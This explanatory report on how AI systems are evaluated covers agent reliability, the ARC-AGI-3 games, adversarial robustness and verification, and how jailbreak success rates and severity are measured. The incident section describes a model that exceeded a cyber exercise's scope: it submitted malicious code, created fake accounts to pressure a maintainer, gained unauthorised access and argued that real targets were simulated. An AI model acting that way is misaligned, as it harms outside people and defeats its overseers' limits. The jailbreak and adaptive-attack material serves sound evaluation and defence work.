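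The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Over 24 months of releases, they became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable, with moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. The study did not include the most recent models of late 2026, so it can't show whether the pattern has continued.

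Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but many did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. An assessor might expect the opposite and miss this weakness by testing only tool failures. To measure both effects, the researchers divide accuracy after the change by accuracy before it, so an agent that performs poorly to begin with again has little accuracy to lose.

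Faulty tests can also make agents look unreliable. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, the agents' measured calibration improved, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

They leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) goes further and combines no measures. It asks assessors to set a minimum acceptable result before the runs begin, to add runs where results vary or mistakes have serious consequences, and to report how long an agent takes to return to a safe state.

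### Games without instructions

A task is new to an agent in a stronger sense if nobody explains the rules or the aim. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small games of this kind. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a handful of keys, and must work out what the game is about from the effects of its actions. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed.

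To test for novelty, the designers also checked whether one program could solve two games in less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too similar. They published 25 easier games and kept 110 private, which they deliberately made different from the public ones.

The score for a level compares the agent's number of actions with that of a typical successful human player:

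level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as a human to complete a level scores 25% on that level, and one that doesn't complete it scores nothing. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, an agent that completed only the introductory level, at human efficiency, would score 6.7%.

In March 2026 the best models scored between 0.10% and 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, so they completed almost nothing efficiently. Before the benchmark's full launch, a program that systematically mapped each game's states had clearly outperformed language models, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025).

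By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a result verified by ARC Prize and reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The formula squares the ratio of human to model actions, so 70.3% could mean that the model finished every level with about 19% more actions than the human baseline, or that it left some levels unfinished.

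The setup, often called a harness, is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. The standard harness has five short sentences of instructions and no tools. The foundation had shown in March how much the harness matters. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried those harnesses on the other games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. In another game, it scored 0.0% either way.

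A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, since a different setup may bring it out. A high score with a harness may partly measure what the harness's builders knew about the games. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) notes that purpose-built harnesses now do well on the public games, which is weak evidence about games their builders have never seen. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% is similarly weak evidence depends on what the adaptation supplied. Better memory between moves would help with any long task, while advice on how such games work would help only with games like these. Anyone planning to use an agent should test it with the setup it will have at work, on tasks the setup's builders haven't seen.

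The rise from under 1% to 70.3% on the standard setup is still a large gain in handling private games. But by November the benchmark's format had been public for months, and developers could generate practice games in the same style. The foundation believes this happened with its earlier benchmarks. Its evidence is that Gemini 3, given grids of numbers, correctly matched the numbers to the colours those benchmarks use, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmarks nor the colours. A high score now shows that a model can learn an unseen game of a familiar type. This is valuable, but it is closer to handling an unlisted condition of a familiar type than a type of situation nobody considered.

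### Agents that acted on real systems

An agent exploring a game can only lose points, but one with internet access can affect people outside the test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a security exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went outside the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's general-release models.

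UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. The other 34 runs had no such actions, so at that rate an assessor who ran the exercise once would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

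AISI's researchers then replayed the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results with models from other companies.

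Anthropic had found something similar in four earlier incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, so the assessors had not foreseen the situation either. When Anthropic edited one record to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

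An assessor can't rely on asking a model which actions would be harmful. A correct answer shows that the model can recognise harm when asked, but not that it will check for harm unprompted during a task, or stop if it finds any.

As in CoinRun, the agents remained capable while doing something their supervisors did not want, but it is less clear that they had learned a wrong goal. Anthropic points out that in the four earlier incidents the models pursued no aim beyond solving the assigned exercise, and sometimes tried to stop it, so the failure may lie in how they treated the exercise's limits. A score that counts only retrieved data would miss that failure and might even reward it.

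Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. That view is plausible for these actions, but it extends evidence from one type of task to others. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that assessors treat unwanted behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better in the replays, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models recognised the test.

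## How is resistance to a defined attack measured?

Assessors can define an attack on an image classifier by stating exactly which changes the attacker may make to an image. They can then search for the most damaging allowed change, and sometimes prove that no allowed change alters the classifier's answer. Attacks on an agent working on a real network are harder to define, because assessors cannot list everything that can vary.

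### An attack as a search

Take a classifier f and an image x with the correct label y. The attacker may submit any image z whose distance from x is at most ε. Under the L∞ norm with ε = 8, for example, the attacker may raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 levels on its scale from 0 to 255. With a loss L that is large when the classifier is wrong, the worst the attacker can do is

worst-case loss(x, y) = max L(f(z), y), over all z with d(x, z) ≤ ε

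Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe the most popular way to search for this maximum, projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Compute the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small rise in each colour value.
2. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the limit.
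4. Repeat many times, and check whether the label has changed.

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly in every version the attack allows, including the unaltered one.

Nobody can check every allowed version of an image. A photograph in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by at most 2 levels up or down allows about 5³⁰⁷² versions, a number with more than 2,000 digits. Assessors instead report the share of images that the classifier gets right and on which their attack finds no failure. They call this share robust accuracy too.

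### Reading the curve

Assessors often plot robust accuracy against ε. The curve starts at the ordinary accuracy, where ε is zero. Suppose robust accuracy falls from 90% at zero to 75% at 2 levels, 58% at 4 and 30% at 8. A buyer who expects changes of up to 4 levels can read off 58%, and a buyer who needs 75% can see that the classifier tolerates changes of up to 2 levels. The curves of two classifiers can cross, so the classifier with the higher robust accuracy at one value of ε may have the lower at another.

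The shape of the curve can also reveal a faulty test. True robust accuracy never rises with ε, because a larger set of allowed changes contains the smaller one. If the measured curve rises, the attack missed something at the larger ε. At an ε of 128 levels, an attacker can turn any photograph into the same plain grey square. A classifier gives that square a single label, so its true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes is at most 10%. If the measured accuracy is 40%, the attack is too weak.

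### Upper and lower limits

When an attack fails on an image, a better one might still succeed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. Certified accuracy is a lower limit. It is the share of images for which there is a proof that no allowed change alters the model's correct answer.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report both limits for two networks trained to be easy to verify, with an allowed change of 2 levels. For each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, a verification program had 1,000 seconds to find either a proof that the network gets every allowed version right or a counterexample, an allowed version that it gets wrong.

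| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved | Undecided | True robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

CNN-7's certified accuracy is almost 6 points higher than the wide network's. But the ranges overlap, so the wide network may be more robust and just harder to verify. The limits apply to these 10,000 images. For new images from the same source, sampling adds about a point of uncertainty either way.

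### Attacks adapted to the defence

A defence can stop an attack without making the classifier more robust. Suppose a classifier's logits for two classes are 2 and 0. The gradient of the usual loss is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, here 12%. If the developers multiply all logits by 100, every answer stays the same, but that probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Measured robust accuracy goes up, although the altered images that fooled the classifier before still fool it.

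Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model. The gradient was zero for almost every colour value, so PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to get a much more accurate assessment.

Assessors therefore need adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defence works and limited only by the threat model. Any later change to the defence requires a new adaptive attack.

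How the attacker adapts depends on what blocks the search. If the defence first cleans up the image with a filter that has no usable gradient, the attacker can run the real filter when computing the model's output and substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence randomly changes each image, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. If the gradient is useless throughout, the attacker can try small changes to the image and keep those that move the model's scores towards an error.

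Many published defences have failed against such attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting attacked images, and that later work got past seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018. The developers of these defences had often tested them only against weak or fixed attacks.

By 2020 developers tested nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks, but the tests still often overstated robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, although almost all the original papers had used adaptive attacks. Most of the defences gave no benefit at all. Developers had commonly reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing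 it to fit their own. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences before knowing the results and reported on all of them, but the sample wasn't random, so it doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. In 2025, researchers found that adaptive attacks also got past most of the language-model defences they examined.

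Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. That may change now that AI agents can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. Automating these attacks would let developers test defences much better, but it would also help attackers.

### Standard attacks and leaderboards

Assessors still need a common test to compare models. Croce and Hein built one, AutoAttack, from four attacks that the user doesn't have to tune. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, doesn't need them.

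An image counts as robust only if all the attacks fail on it. Suppose a classifier gets 100 unaltered images right, and each of two attacks succeeds on 40 of them. If both succeed on the same 40, robust accuracy is at most 60%, but if the two sets of images have no overlap, it is at most 20%. Averaging the two attacks' results would give 60% in both cases.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommend it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

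The leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by such tests, and its CIFAR-10 ranking for changes of up to 8 levels shows why a standard test isn't enough. In April 2026 the first-placed model had 93.68% ordinary accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The second-placed model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have placed it above the first, but an attack adapted to its extra component lowered the figure to 73.10%.

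Those figures are upper limits, and the leaderboard gives no lower ones. For the same allowed change, the better of the two CNN-7 networks that Ladner and colleagues describe has a certified accuracy of 35.49%, and its true robust accuracy is at most 36.83%. It classifies only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly. Developers therefore have to choose between a network whose modest performance they can prove and one whose much better performance has been tested only against the attacks tried so far.

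The leaderboard is also a poor guide to current systems because its 98 CIFAR-10 models for this kind of change date from 2018 to 2024 (*VanillaBench*, 2026).

### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system meets a requirement. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), part of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, explains how to apply it to neural networks. The analyst describes the network as a precise model, states the requirement as a mathematical formula, and uses a formal method to check the model against the formula. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

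Solvers combine equations for the network with the condition that its answer is wrong, then search for an allowed input that satisfies them all. If none exists, the requirement holds. Many networks consist of neurons that output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. Each neuron therefore has two cases, and a network with n undecided neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations.

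Abstract interpretation avoids most of these cases by pushing a whole set of inputs through the network at once. Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between 0 and 2 and computes

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

and the requirement is that y stays above −0.5. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y must lie between −1 and 2. That range is too wide to prove the requirement. The method has ignored that both terms depend on the same x, and no input really makes y negative.

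The analyst can split the input range in two and bound y again on each half. For x between 0 and 1, the second term is always 0, so y lies between 0 and 1. For x between 1 and 2, the first term lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. Both ranges are above −0.5, which completes the proof. This method is called branch and bound, and the leading programs combine it with tighter ways of bounding the output. For a large network, the program can run out of time because there are too many pieces to check.

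Reachability analysis extends the idea to networks that act repeatedly. For a network that steers a car, the analyst computes all the positions the car could reach within a set time and checks that none is too close to another vehicle.

The standard also separates local from global properties. A local property covers only inputs close to one test input, for example that a particular photograph of a car keeps its label when rotated by up to 5 degrees. It guarantees nothing about other photographs. A global property holds for all possible inputs. Global properties are practical to specify when each input has a clear meaning, such as the speed and bearing of an approaching aircraft, but much harder for images, because no simple formula describes every picture of a car.

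### How far verification scales

At the 2026 competition, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases (94%) in the main track. The total depends heavily on small networks, since nearly a third of the cases involve sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The table shows the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
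| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Difficulty depends on more than a network's size. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest of these networks, but some of its cases let the attacker change only a single pixel. The vision transformers are tiny, yet the winner left more than a third of their cases undecided. Large language models are also transformers and have billions of parameters, so proofs of this kind for a current chatbot are unlikely soon. The organisers of several benchmarks removed the easy cases, so the percentages don't describe ordinary images.

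The reliability of a proof also depends on the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues counted wrong results or missing counterexamples from eight of the thirteen programs, including one from the winner and 94 from NeuralSAT. On the vision transformers, the program ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, far more than any rival. That may be a real advance, but the benchmark's makers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so the benchmark was unlikely to expose a program that wrongly reported proofs. ACT also had ten wrong results elsewhere. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that others can check.

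The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 cases with no wrong results. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, so the lack of good verification software may become less of an obstacle than the mathematics.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of size by treating the network as a black box. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a system that adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and gives the most common answer. Colour values range from 0 to 1, and the noise added to each follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

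Let p_A be a lower limit on the probability of the most common answer, and p_B an upper limit on the probability of any other. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change for any alteration with an L2 size below

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If p_B is set to 1 − p_A, this simplifies to R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). With noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of at least 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

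A network whose two answers meet at a flat boundary shows why. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations of the noise away from the image, a distance of 1.16. An attacker who moves the image by less than that still leaves more than half of the copies on the correct side. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for any network that classifies 99% of the noisy copies correctly.

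The system has to estimate that 99% from samples. At 99.9% confidence, about 99.1% of 100,000 noisy copies must get the same label to support a lower limit of 99%. Even if all 100,000 do, the lower limit is only 99.993%, which gives a radius of about 1.9. The curve of certified accuracy therefore drops to zero at 1.9, even for a classifier that would withstand much larger changes.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise.

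| Noise σ | Accuracy without an attack | Radius | Certified accuracy at that radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute, while a prediction without one took a fraction of a second. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it. The system abstains when the vote is too close, and an attacker may be able to force it to abstain by pushing an image towards the decision boundary.

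### Inside and outside the stated set

A proof covers every input in the stated set, including those nobody imagined, but none outside it. Testing a sample of perturbations gives no guarantee about the untested ones. For example, if a proof covers all changes of up to 2 levels to each colour value in an image, it also covers an unknown sensor fault that shifts the values in that image by no more than 2 levels.

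But proofs exist only for small sets of changes. A radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change 1,000 colour values by 8 levels each. A slight movement of the camera might change all 150,528 values of an ImageNet-sized photograph by 10 levels, a distance of about 15. A certificate with a radius of 1.16 does not cover that change, though a person would barely notice it.

With text, the set can be hard to interpret. In the competition's sentence benchmark, the makers rewrote each sentence in several ways, converted each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around them. A proof covers every point in the box, including points that may not correspond to any sentence, but it doesn't cover a paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box.

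A proof that an answer is stable also doesn't show that it is right. Assessors can check the answer on a test image because they know the correct label, but they don't have that label in use. If a network trained only on cars and trucks labels 99% of the noisy copies of a dog image "truck", the smoothed classifier will certify "truck" with the same radius of 1.16.

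## How is a security threat turned into an estimate of risk?

To estimate how much harm attackers will do, assessors start from a threat model, measure an attack success rate under it, and combine that rate with figures for how often attackers try, how many attempts each one makes, and how much damage they can do once they succeed. A company can't estimate that harm from a robust accuracy of 70% alone.

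### From a threat model to expected harm

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot that can issue refunds (all figures about the shop are invented). The threat model describes a fraudster who has an ordinary customer account, can only type messages, and wants a refund that the shop doesn't owe. Testers play this fraudster and succeed in 2% of conversations. If the shop expects 5,000 such conversations a year and loses £150 on average when one succeeds, its expected loss is

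attempts × success rate × average harm = 5,000 × 0.02 × £150 = £15,000 a year

Every factor involves an assumption. The threat model has to describe the real attackers, and this one leaves out an employee who edits the chatbot's instructions. The 2% is only useful if real fraudsters are about as skilled as the testers and the testers counted only conversations that would have cost the shop money. The number of attempts may depend on the success rate, since fraudsters who succeed tend to try again and tell others. The average of £150 may leave out the rare fraudster who finds a way to trigger thousands of refunds overnight.

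If the worry is that a language model will help someone harm other people, the calculation needs another factor, because the attacker might have managed without the model:

added harm = attempts × success rate × (q₁ − q₀) × average harm

Here q₁ is the probability that an attacker who gets the model's help goes on to cause the harm, and q₀ is the same attacker's probability without it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) provides some evidence on this factor. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus as a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 5% of people succeed with the internet alone, about 20% succeed with a model (13% to 29% over the interval). If only 1% succeed with the internet alone, about 4.5% succeed with a model. The added probability is then 3.5 percentage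 points instead of 15, so the estimate depends heavily on the baseline, which assessors also have to measure. Writing a protocol is also only one of many steps towards causing harm.

### When can two success rates be compared?

Developers often use success rates to claim progress. OpenAI reports that its model Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Both figures come from the same set of tests, which makes them easier to compare. But if OpenAI collected those jailbreaks by attacking older models, the figures would be weaker evidence of how well Astra resists attacks designed for it.

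Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of this kind don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They say a comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better, however large the trial. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

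To state that quantity, they propose a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

1. success criteria s, which define exactly which responses to a request count as undesirable;
2. a goal distribution D, which gives the probability of each harmful request that an attacker might pursue;
3. conditions C, which set out the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

The true attack success probability for a single attempt is then

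α = P(s(response, request) = 1), with the request drawn from D under conditions C

Testers can't observe α directly, so they replace D with a list of requests and s with a judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. Both replacements can introduce errors. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about tips for using adult dating apps, and answering it would break no reasonable policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in the set's political category against OpenAI's policy at the time. They found that answering would clearly break the policy for one request and clearly not for two, while the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such a list may only show that the model answers ordinary questions.

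### One attempt or a hundred

An attacker whom a chatbot refuses can simply ask again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

For p = 1% and K = 100, that is about 63%. But the same average can arise in different ways, as with agents that repeat a task.

| How success is spread over requests | One attempt | 100 attempts |
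| --- | --- | --- |
| Every request succeeds 1% of the time | 1% | 63% |
| One request in ten succeeds 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 10% |
| One request in a hundred always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% |

Testers who try 1,000 requests once each will see about ten successes in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, they have to repeat the same requests. If attempts are independent and their average success rate is 1%, the first row is the worst case and the last row is the best. An attacker who learns from each refusal could have a better than 63% chance of success.

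The shop faces the same problem. If 5,000 is actually the number of fraudsters, and each tries up to ten times and stops after one refund, a 2% success rate per conversation could mean that up to 18% of them succeed. That would raise the expected loss from £15,000 to about £137,000.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how repeating a harmful request affects its chance of success on two versions of Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. For single responses, the success rate stayed at about 20% under all but the most random settings. When they counted a request as successful if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the rate was far higher and rose with randomness. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance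 to others that had practically none, and a small chance adds up over 49 attempts.

An unequal number of attempts explains a misleading result in earlier research. One team reported that its jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an established method. The team generated 392 responses per request with its own method and had a program pick the most promising, but generated only one response per request with the established method. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

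Simply repeating a request can rival elaborate jailbreak methods. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 attempts each, the best method reached 88% on that model and most of the others less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, anyone who reports a best-of-50 success rate for a jailbreak should also report the rate for 50 attempts with the unaltered request.

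### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

Judges make mistakes. If a judge catches a share t of real successes and wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, the expected result is

measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues calculate this effect for two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, when the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. For the first system, t is 76% and f is 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, t is 90% and f is 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks much less safe only because the judge errs differently on its responses.

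False alarms matter most for well-defended systems. If 1% of attacks truly succeed, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses would produce a measured success rate of nearly 6%. Repeated attempts make the error worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses at random, a best-of-100 test will show a 63% success rate against a model that never complied.

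These errors have reversed the ranking of two models in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite figures for a published attack that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. When ChatGPT was the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers choose their judges. Of 76 papers on attacking language models, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many others took their definition from an earlier paper or left it to the judging program.

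They then applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models to one type of attack. Depending on the judge and the model, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator found 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference that could easily be chance. The judges disagreed about which model was weaker. One put the success rate at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while another put it at 3.5% and 7.7%. The first had missed 14 attacks that got Llama 3 to produce misinformation, such as fake news. The second had flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator considered harmless, and 32 of these appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

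Judges sometimes disagreed because they defined success differently. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an obviously absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged the story for violence, while two others treated it as parody. Judges can assess whether a model followed the request or whether its answer could cause harm, but a risk estimate needs the assessment of harm. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When a judge scored responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

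The human labels came from one person, so they aren't a perfect reference either. The judges did agree on large differences. All eight gave a second type of attack a success rate at least 58 points higher than the first. The choice of judge is therefore most likely to mislead when success rates are low or similar across systems, as they often are for well-defended models.

Companies and attackers can also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026, and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak.

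### How much effort an attacker needs

Evaluators also measure the time or money an attack requires, because even a 100% success rate means little if it took a month of expert work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, which Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares to a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information out of a model. According to AISI, its experts found one for every system they had tested by December 2025. For requests about biological misuse, finding one took them 10 minutes on one leading model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later, about 40 times as long.

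The Decoder reports that, in a later test on cyber misuse, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. This result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was easier to break than the model that took seven hours, because the requests were different. According to AISI, jailbreaks are often much easier to find for malicious requests outside biological misuse, so a model's robustness on its developer's best-defended topic is weak evidence of its robustness on others.

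More capable models are not automatically harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. It attributes most of the difference to how much effort developers put into their defences.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures an attacker's effort in money. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated what it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reports that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while the testers failed to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That failure puts a lower limit on the cost only for attackers no better than the testers.

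To turn effort into a success rate, assessors need to know how skilled real attackers are and how long they persist. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the 7-hour one. But if someone published that jailbreak, others might copy it as quickly as the expert in the 10-minute test, who applied a publicly known weakness. A risk estimate should therefore include how soon the developer would notice a published jailbreak and fix it. Developers can't fix copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

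AISI also warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because an answer can be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

### Severity scores

Security teams often rank flaws by severity instead of estimating expected harm. The software industry's usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much the attack would damage the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. Under version 3.1, a flaw that anyone on the internet can easily use to take over a system completely scores 9.8. The same flaw scores 8.1 if the attack depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control.

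CVSS suits language models poorly. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon harms people outside the system and may leave the system undamaged. The jailbreak may also work only once in fifty attempts, but the base score has no entry for a success rate. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, has developed an extension called AIVSS, which adds ratings for traits of AI agents, such as autonomy and access to tools.

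Anthropic has drafted a scale specifically for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It has five levels, from 0 for informational findings to 4 for critical ones, and rates each jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little work it takes to turn the technique into a running attack;
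- discoverability, or how easily attackers can obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the severity level is 0 whatever the other ratings are. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, it would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A severity level can therefore go out of date even if neither the model nor the jailbreak changes.

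Otherwise, assessors add the four ratings to get a provisional level. Adding them is reasonable if every point stands for the same multiple of risk. If each point meant three times the risk, two points would mean nine times, so adding points would amount to multiplying risk factors. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below but doesn't say how many times. A point for discoverability adds as much to the total as a point for capability gain.

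Assessors may raise the provisional level if they think it underestimates the danger, for instance because no fix is likely soon, but they are not allowed to lower it. This stops a company from lowering the level after the calculation, though the four ratings still depend on judgement.

### Multiplying ranges

Severity scores help a team decide which flaw to fix first, but they can't show whether a safeguard is worth its price. Two flaws with a CVSS score of 9.8 can cause very different losses if criminals try to exploit one every day and ignore the other. A quantitative model includes the number of attempts, so it estimates harm in pounds, injuries or another unit.

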